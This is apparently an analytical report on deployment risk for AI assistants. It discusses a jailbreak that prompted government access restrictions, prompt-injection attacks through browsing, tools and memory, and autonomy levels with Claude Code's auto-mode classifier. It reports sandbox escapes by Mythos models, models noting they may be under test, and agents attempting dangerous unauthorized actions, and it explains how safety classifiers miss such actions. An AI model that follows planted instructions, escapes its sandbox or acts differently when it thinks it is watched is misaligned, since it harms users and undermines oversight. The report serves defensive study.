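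The government was worried about a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's account of its own product is correct, the jailbreak added little to what an attacker could already do.

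The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Access then came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
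| 26 June | No customers | US government approves more than 100 US institutions |
| 1 July | Users worldwide | A set of US organizations, with talks on restoring other partners |

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported the approval on 26 June, the day OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) confirmed Fable's return. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also flagged more innocent coding requests, so the settlement inconvenienced honest programmers everywhere.

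### Why Anthropic could not narrow one axis alone

Axios reported that the order restricted access by nationality as well as location, covering every location outside the United States and all foreign persons inside it. Blocking access from other countries would not have been enough, because a French engineer in California, with an American network address and perhaps an American bank card, would have kept access.

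Anthropic also couldn't identify many of the people using its models. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that companies build the models into internal tools and automated systems that send requests through an API. Anthropic may know which company is paying, but not which employee made a request or that person's nationality.

Asking users to declare their nationality wouldn't have solved this. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 700 are foreign nationals, and a quick check identifies 90% of the foreign nationals. The other 70 keep their access. A similar error rate may be tolerable in a system that guesses users' ages, since the developer can correct mistakes later. Under the Commerce Department's order, each of those 70 people could put Anthropic in breach, and Axios reported that failure to comply would bring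 financial and civil penalties. Anthropic could reliably exclude all 700 foreign nationals only by excluding the 300 Americans as well.

A developer can't narrow a deployment along one axis alone unless it can enforce that limit separately. The order as written didn't cut off Americans in the United States, but Anthropic had to withdraw two products from all users, in every country and through every channel.

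The partial return supports this reading. The letter of 26 June let approved organizations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, and it exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic can check whether a request comes from an approved organization's account, so once the government restricted access by organization instead of nationality, the company could restore access for some customers and not others. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the controls stayed in place for every organization the government hadn't explicitly approved.

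A narrower order might have worked from the start, depending on what the government feared. Semafor reports that US officials were also concerned about Mythos partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic could have closed one partner's account without affecting the others. A jailbreak of Fable 5 was harder to contain this way, because any member of the public might use it. That includes Americans, so a rule based on nationality would have left an American criminal with full access.

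Jeffrey Kessler, the department official in charge of export controls, defended the process before a congressional committee in July, saying that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and didn't need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Members of both parties questioned the agency's approach, and one Democrat objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

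Anthropic could have kept at least some Americans connected if it had recorded users' nationality in advance. OpenAI already verifies the identity of individual users in its Daybreak program. But a service with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect passports from all of them in case a government someday restricted access by nationality, and this still wouldn't identify the people behind a business customer's API account. It seems more practical for a developer to work out which boundaries it can enforce within a day, such as country of registration, named organization or model version, and to tell regulators before they need to write an order.

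## Adding tools, browsing and persistent memory

If an assistant only answers typed questions, the only person who can attack it is the one typing. Once it reads web pages, anyone who can publish a web page can try, including people who never open an account or go through an identity check.

Browsing, tools, connectors and memory each widen a chat assistant's deployment envelope differently. Browsing brings in text that strangers wrote. Tools let the assistant act outside the chat, such as by sending an email or changing a booking. Connectors give it access to private data in an inbox, a calendar or a company's records. Memory carries information between sessions, so a mistake or a planted instruction in one conversation can affect later ones.

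The energy supplier might let its assistant look up rival tariffs on the web, read customers' billing records and bank details, send emails, and remember that a customer owns an electric car. In the expression n × p × s × (1 − r), each feature raises p by adding ways to fail, and access to bank details raises s because there is more to lose. But how much a feature raises them depends heavily on which other features the assistant already has.

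### How prompt injection works

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, hoping the system will follow them. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, and the page contains an instruction to do something else. The user may never notice the instruction, because web pages can contain text that software can read but people can't see.

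The attack works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the model can't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from those that come from other sources. Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects data such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but nobody has found an equally dependable way to separate instructions from data for a general-purpose language model.

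Willison distinguishes jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker, from prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim. A model can get better at resisting one while getting worse at resisting the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But in tests as an agent, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A developer therefore can't use jailbreak results to judge whether browsing is safe.

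Vetting users doesn't help much either, since the attacker is the author of a web page or the sender of an email. A pilot with a thousand carefully chosen users can still expose the assistant to the whole web.

### Eight combinations, one leak

Willison's "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can trick an assistant that has all three into fetching private data and sending it to the attacker. An assistant either has or lacks each one, so there are 2³ = 8 combinations:

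| Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out | What a planted instruction could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Nothing, because none reaches the assistant |
| Yes | No | No | Nothing, for the same reason |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing, for the same reason |
| No | Yes | No | Distort the answer that the user sees |
| Yes | Yes | No | Distort the answer, but no data leaves |
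| No | Yes | Yes | Send messages, but with no private data in them |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Send private data to the attacker |

Suppose the energy supplier's assistant can see bank details, read rival suppliers' websites and send emails to any address. Taking away any one of these abilities prevents a web page from being used to steal the bank details. An assistant without all three can still go wrong in other ways. For example, one that can see billing records and send emails, but reads no untrusted content, could send a customer's bill to someone else with the same surname by mistake.

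It can be hard to tell which row an assistant belongs in. Willison points out that a tool can send data out just by loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click. A tool that reads email supplies both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send an email. Researchers found all three ingredients in GitHub's official connector, which could read public reports filed by strangers, read private code and publish changes.

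Browsing often supplies two parts of the trifecta, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because requesting a page also sends information to whoever runs the site. Willison describes an attack by the security firm PromptArmor on Antigravity, a Google coding tool. A poisoned web page led the tool's AI model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then send them out by visiting a malicious site. If an assistant already has access to private data, adding browsing can therefore complete the trifecta on its own.

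### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an AI agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate externally.

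If a task needs all three properties, the agent needs supervision from a person or some other reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ingredient. For example, an agent that deletes a user's inbox because of a malicious email has all three of Meta's properties, even though no data has leaked.

Meta gives an example of a permitted agent for each pair. A travel assistant may search the web and use a customer's private information (AB) if a person confirms every booking. A research assistant may browse and fill in forms anywhere (AC) if its browser is isolated and has none of the user's logins. An internal coding agent may change a company's live systems (BC) if it reads only material from trusted authors.

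An agent may also switch pairs during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web text remains in the model's context and could take effect as soon as communication was restored.

Meta accepts that the rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also depends on the barriers around the agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic put its models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, that it had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Most of the tasks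 were impossible without escaping, so the rates aren't typical of ordinary use, but they show that an agent can find private data its developer thought was out of reach.

### Claude in Chrome, from 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic's browser extension has all three parts of the trifecta. It reads web pages, uses the accounts the user is logged in to, and can click buttons and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced a pilot in August 2025 with 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic advised them to begin with trusted sites and avoid sensitive ones, and it blocked some categories of sites, including financial services.

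Anthropic had tested the extension on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The new safety measures cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. One attack they stopped was an email posing as a security notice, which had previously got Claude to delete the user's emails without asking. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as form fields that people can't see, the measures cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. All the tests used a mode in which Claude asks for fewer approvals, so an attentive user might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded.

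An attack success rate of one in nine is high for software that can act in someone's inbox. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks. But he had written two days earlier that he expected the whole concept of such a browser extension to be "fatally flawed".

An attack success rate is the chance that an attack works once the assistant encounters it, not the chance that a session goes wrong. Suppose the energy supplier's assistant consults the web in 200,000 conversations a week and encounters a planted instruction in 1 of every 10,000, or 20 a week. At a success rate of 11.2%, about two attacks a week would succeed, compared with about one a month at 1.4%.

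A laboratory test can't measure the figure of 1 in 10,000, because that rate depends on how many people think the product is worth attacking. A pilot can measure it, but only for a product with 1,000 users, which few attackers would bother to target. Anthropic could still learn from the pilot which sites people visited and what they asked for, and planned to use this to improve its safeguards.

The extension opened to all Max subscribers on 24 November 2025, and to Pro, Team and Enterprise customers on 18 December. General release followed in 2026. Each expansion after the August pilot brought new features as well as more users. By November the extension could run scheduled tasks and work across several tabs, and in December Anthropic linked it to Claude Code, its programming tool. The general release let Claude act without asking when an automated check classified the action as safe.

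### What the attack rates of 2026 measure

In the general release, Anthropic uses two main safeguards around the model. Probes scan web pages and emails for likely prompt injections and warn Claude about them. A classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request, and blocks the action if it doesn't match.

The rates below come from Anthropic's report of November 2025 and from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published with the 2026 release.

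| Model | Test | Safeguards around the model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | None | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Those of November 2025 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | None | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | Those of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | None | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 | 2026 | Probes and classifier | 0% |
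| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | Probes and classifier | 0.3% |

On the first test, the November safeguards prevented more than four fifths of the successful attacks on Opus 4.5. On the 2026 test, which uses stronger attacks from professional testers, they prevented about one in twenty. The tests also differ in their settings and grading, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. The 1.4% figure depended on the attacks used, and was a poor guide to how the product would fare against the next set.

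The newer models are clearly harder to attack, since Opus 5 without safeguards did much better than Opus 4.5 with them. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on the browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. But even if these were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three. Real attackers also look for whatever the tests missed rather than choosing attacks at random. Anthropic reports a success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, measured against a combination of attack techniques already known to be effective.

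How well a model resists an attack also depends on the feature through which the attack arrives. In February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Good results in the coding environment would not have justified letting the model operate a graphical interface.

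The graphical-interface figures also show that repeated attempts can turn a fairly unlikely attack into a likely one. The success rate reached 79% after 200 attempts, though it would have done so by the eighth if the attempts had been independent. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, The Decoder reports a success rate after 15 attempts of 2.0% against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

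Other companies' products have had similar trouble. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that prompt injections succeeded up to 92% of the time against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which are now old. In August 2026, researchers from the security company Zenity demonstrated attacks on five browser agents, described in SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. Perplexity's Comet could write to local files, which let them take over an entire computer in about five seconds. They also made Anthropic's extension send phishing emails and made Gemini in Chrome delete servers that a user rented from Amazon. Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported. The other companies said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, already knew about them or didn't think they were worth fixing.

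Zenity's demonstrations and Anthropic's near-zero rates can both be accurate. A demonstration proves that an attack can work without measuring how often such attacks succeed, and a test set gives a rate only for the attacks in it. Both companies also have a stake in their results, since Anthropic was testing its own product and Zenity sells protection for AI agents. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from another security vendor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers*. Developers have made progress against known attacks, but that doesn't justify setting the risk from browsing to zero in a safety case.

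### When a mistake outlasts the session

Without memory, a mistake by an assistant usually ends with the conversation. Suppose the energy supplier's assistant wrongly stores that a customer is on the night tariff. She asks it two questions a week, one of which depends on her tariff, and nobody notices the error for 26 weeks. That one mistake produces 26 wrong answers. Memory therefore raises s, the harm from a single failure. It may also lower r, because she has little reason to doubt an answer that is the same every time.

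An attacker can plant the false entry. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could write an instruction into ChatGPT's memory that made it send the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI responded by blocking the route used to send the data. A person's browsing history can also serve as a kind of memory, because browser agents can read and summarize it. SC Media reports that Zenity's researchers could add false entries to it in all five products, making it appear that a user had visited extreme pornography sites or researched embarrassing illnesses.

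Memory also creates a gap in the Rule of Two, which applies within a session. Suppose an assistant reads web pages on Monday with no access to private data, and an attacker's page gets it to store an instruction. On Tuesday it opens the customer's records and sends emails, but doesn't browse. Each session seems to have only two of the three properties, yet the stored instruction can make the assistant email the customer's data to the attacker on Tuesday. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window (the text available to the model), but an assistant that loads old memories doesn't start with one. The rule can still work if the developer treats anything saved from an untrusted session as untrusted whenever the assistant retrieves it.

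Over long use, memory could also change an assistant's tone. If the assistant notes that a user dislikes being corrected, it may correct her less, and her pleased replies may lead it to store more notes of the same kind. This drift would differ from user to user, so it would be harder to see in averages than the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too agreeable, which changed the model for everyone. The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain, but a developer can test for it.

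Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a measure of drift between two versions of a system. It is the share of requests for which the versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person. A developer could apply the same measure to memory:

D = P(outcome with empty memory ≠ outcome with accumulated memory)

If 30 of 1,000 test requests change from "pass to a person" to "answer" once the assistant has six months of memories, D is 3%, and those 30 requests need a closer look. As Abbas and colleagues point out, D doesn't detect changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. An assistant that starts praising a customer's faulty calculation has still "answered", so someone also has to check whether it still points out errors.

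Information can also leak from one context to another. Two people who share an account may see each other's questions reflected in the answers, or a medical detail mentioned at home may turn up in a work document. Attackers may also seek out stored information. Abbas and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 that extracted data from agents' memory without access to the systems' internal workings.

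### Viewing, deleting, scoping and expiry

Abbas and colleagues argue that developers should treat memory as a governed data store, with rules for what the assistant may write, which sessions may retrieve it and how long memories last. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how well such rules work, but the purpose of each is fairly clear.

Letting users view their saved memories helps them find false entries, if they check and understand them. A memory's scope determines where it applies. The energy supplier could keep separate memories for each person on a shared account. It could also stop the assistant from saving anything in a session where it has read the open web. A record of each entry's origin, which Abbas and colleagues call provenance, helps staff find everything that came from a malicious page.

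Expiry limits how long a mistake can last. If tariff memories expired after four weeks, the customer in the example would get 4 wrong answers instead of 26. But the same rule could be dangerous if it deleted a note that someone depends on medical equipment at home, because the supplier needs to know that before a power cut. Expiry times therefore have to differ by type of information.

Deletion is easiest when memories are stored outside the model, because the developer can remove an entry without retraining it. But the assistant may already have derived other entries from the one being removed. Suppose a customer mentions that she has lost her job. The assistant stores this, then adds "offer payment plans" and "likely to miss payments". If she deletes the original note, the other two may remain and reveal roughly what she wanted to remove. Copies may also survive in logs, backups and letters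 that the assistant drafted. If the developer used the conversation to train a model, the information may be in the weights, and Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that people can sometimes recover memorized text from a trained model.

A developer can reduce this problem by recording which entries each new entry came from, so that deleting one also deletes the entries that depend on it. Abbas and colleagues want developers to report deletion tests. For the customer who lost her job, such a test should include questions about payment plans as well as a direct question about her employment. The test still can't establish that every copy is gone.

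### Testing features separately or forbidding combinations

Suppose the energy supplier tests private data, untrusted content and outgoing email separately, then in every pair. Counting the starting point, these tests cover seven of the eight rows in the table, and they find no leaks through prompt injection. They would find none even if the model followed every planted instruction, because the attack needs all three and no test combines them.

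Separate tests are still useful for measuring other failures, such as how often the assistant misreads a tariff, emails the wrong customer or fails to delete a memory. A browsing test can also measure obedience to planted instructions safely, by using a harmless instruction such as adding a particular word to a summary. But the results for Opus 4.6 show that obedience can change greatly with the feature in use, so the developer also has to test the full combination, preferably with fake bank details. Memory adds a fourth ingredient, which brings the number of combinations to 16. It also requires tests that run over several sessions, because an instruction planted in one session may have no effect until a later one.

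Even a test that combines tools, browsing and persistent memory may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than other recent Claude models to remark that they might be in a test. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by forbidding the dangerous combination. If ordinary software prevents a session that has read the web from opening customer records, instructions on a web page can't make the model leak those records in that session, even if it follows them. The energy supplier would lose very little, because one session could look up rival tariffs and pass only the prices, as numbers, to another session that can see the customer's account. The supplier could also restrict outgoing email to the customer's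 registered address.

A browser assistant would lose much more, because many people want it to read their email and act on what it finds. Willison still advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit its rule easily, such as background tasks where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Forbidding combinations therefore seems the right default for a product with a narrow purpose, but the developer of a general assistant will probably have to allow some and rely on attack tests that may soon be out of date.

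## Granting more autonomy and wider action permissions

A developer can give an assistant more freedom by no longer requiring a person to approve each action, or by letting it do things that it couldn't do before, whether or not a person must approve them. For example, the energy supplier can let its assistant pay refunds without a clerk's approval, or it can keep the approval step and raise the refund limit from €50 to €500.

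In the expression n × p × s × (1 − r), removing the clerk lowers r and raising the limit increases s. At 2,000 conversations a week, removing the clerk raised the weekly loss from €100 to €300. If the clerk stays but the higher limit raises the average error from €40 to €200, the weekly loss is €500. With both changes, it is €1,500. A supplier that treats "more autonomy" as a single setting could easily make both changes without realizing they are separate.

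*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice rather than a result of the model's ability. Agency depends on the tools an agent has and corresponds closely to action permissions. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

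### From operator to observer

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same agent and tools, and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and works, and the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms and summarizes reports the user opens |
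| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyzes data |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for direction and preferences | The agent asks which literature to explore further |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles, passwords and consequential actions | The agent asks for a login, then for confirmation of the report's format |
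| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

The step from level 4 to level 5 looks small in this example because a bad report does little damage. It's much larger if the agent can send money. Level 4 also depends on the agent or its software recognizing which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with users who approve everything without thinking.

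### What an action can reach

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), written for public bodies and other regulated organizations, keeps these five roles and adds a matching scale for agency.

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about text that someone supplies | Summarize a document |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no outside access | Flag missing fields in a form |
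| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Search a case-law database |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Create a pending case note for a caseworker to amend |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Submit a filing, update an official record or make a payment |

Two scales of five levels make a grid of 25 positions, and Safin and Balta describe four of them:

| Position | Autonomy | Agency | Example |
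|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Low | Low | A person pastes in a document and copies out the summary |
| Supertool | Low | High | An official triggers each database update or formal notice |
| Autonomous monitor | High | Read-only | An agent scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard |
| Transformative agent | High | High | An agent files contracts from start to finish, writing to official records at every step |

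Safin and Balta consider the supertool and the monitor practical even under strict rules, because a person directs every step the supertool takes and the monitor can't alter any official record. The baseline is safe but hardly worth building. The transformative agent is the most valuable and the hardest to justify. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the system can be trusted only with actions it handles reliably by itself. Safin and Balta sketch this trade-off as a set of qualitative curves, which don't show how much agency to remove in exchange for one more level of autonomy.

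The levels are also coarse. Once the clerk is removed, an assistant that pays €50 refunds belongs in the same corner as an agent that files government contracts. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the actions it may take, the number of systems it reaches, the scale of possible harm and reversibility. One score of 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger. But this rule would put the supertool, the monitor and the transformative agent in the same tier, since the supertool takes irreversible actions and the other two run at autonomy level 5, so the twelve scores are probably more useful to a developer than the tier.

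Autonomy and action permissions interact, so evidence about one may no longer hold when the other changes. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool that can change a database, even if the user's role stayed the same.

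### Reversibility belongs to the action

A clerk's approval can prevent a wrong bank transfer, but it doesn't make the transfer easier to recall once the money has gone out. Safin and Balta therefore put reversibility on the agency scale. A developer who adds an approval step changes the chance of a bad action, but still needs to know how hard it would be to undo one.

This distinction is useful in practice because a developer can make an action reversible without involving anyone. In one method, which Safin and Balta call write staging, the system writes to a draft or pending record that becomes official only after a separate step. Until then, an agency level 5 action is a level 4 action. The energy supplier could hold each refund for two days before sending the money. Another method is tool fencing, in which the tool rejects requests outside set limits. For example, a payment tool can be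 built so that it blocks any payment above €50, or to any account other than the customer's registered one, even if the model has misunderstood its instructions.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the recipient as well as the tool. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. They class these emails as reversible because a colleague who gets the wrong document can correct the mistake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives an email to a customer as an example of an *irreversible* action. Both classifications are reasonable because the recipients differ, but a permission labelled "send email" would cover both kinds of email.

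The same public body also shows how a developer can raise autonomy gradually. At first, an expert could be required to approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped that requirement and sent only low-confidence documents to an expert. This works if the system tends to assign low confidence to its mistakes. It doesn't catch mistakes made with high confidence, and Safin and Balta don't report how many there were.

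### Users loosen the controls themselves

Users, rather than the developer, have made many of the decisions about how much autonomy to grant Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and it originally asked for approval before each change or command unless the user told it not to.

In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work Claude does from a user's message until it next stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

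That is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly limited. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Only about a third of interruptions supply missing context or a correction, and 17% happen because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Interrupting also works badly for actions that take effect at once. A user can stop an agent halfway through a ten-minute rewrite of a program, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone has read it.

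The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the longest one in a thousand going from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users' growing trust, more ambitious projects and product improvements may also have contributed. A developer could therefore leave the model and permission settings unchanged and still find, a few months later, that the agent was working with much less supervision.

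Skill has a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and finds that a typical prompt from a novice sets off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

By June 2026, many Claude Code users had removed most of the approval step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. For 5%, the rule covered every command. Another 43% had allowed something like "any Python program", which is nearly as broad because a Python program can run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

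Outside Claude Code, agents built on Anthropic's models seem to have more supervision. In a sample of 998,481 actions through Anthropic's API, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so 73% is best taken as an upper limit.

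### How auto mode replaces the approver

Anthropic's answer to all this was auto mode, in which software decides whether an action needs to be stopped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can review them later and restore the old version.
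3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

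In Anthropic's early tests, the complete system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried something dangerous that the user hadn't authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

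Auto mode therefore sits somewhere between Feng and colleagues' approver and observer roles. Whether it increases or reduces oversight depends on how the user worked before. It adds a check for users who had switched them all off, and while running it even suspends rules that allow, for example, any Python program. Users who had been reading every request carefully give up that control, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for them.

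### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic argued for making auto mode the default, first citing the finding that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. It took this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The figure is weak evidence on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another one.

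The better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment made for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers rejected six that auto mode had allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

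| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People caught only 5% of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so thinking differently from an AI model did little to help them catch its mistakes.

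Fatigue explains part of the poor result. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rejection rate stayed flat. But even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so asking people less often would not by itself make them good reviewers.

The setting may have made people look worse than they are. Testers' own work wasn't at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting a company database, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. They also lacked a project owner's knowledge of which files matter and what she meant by "clean up". This knowledge is useful because the classifier tends to fail by misjudging the user's consent, but it helps least in a study that uses clearly dangerous commands in an unfamiliar project.

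Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% could mean that everyone pays attention about a seventh of the time, or that about a seventh of people read everything and the rest read nothing. In the second case, a company that employs careful reviewers might do far better than the average.

Even so, these objections probably don't reverse the gap for typical users, because it is so large. In auto mode, the share of dangerous commands that get through falls from 86.4% to 11%, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for the same number to get through. This could happen if people left agents running overnight on much larger jobs, which is one of the uses Anthropic promotes.

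### What the production sessions add

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

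Unlike the experiment, these sessions had real work at stake, but users chose their own mode. People who choose auto mode may be more experienced or may reserve it for safer projects, which would make it look better than it is. They may also use it for longer and riskier jobs, which would make it look worse. These figures don't show which effect is larger. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's finding that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests.

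The percentages also don't account for how often sessions are flagged. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 flagged manual sessions (6.3%) and 72 flagged auto mode sessions (2.4%), so auto mode would have the higher total despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the figures don't establish that auto mode causes less harm per session.

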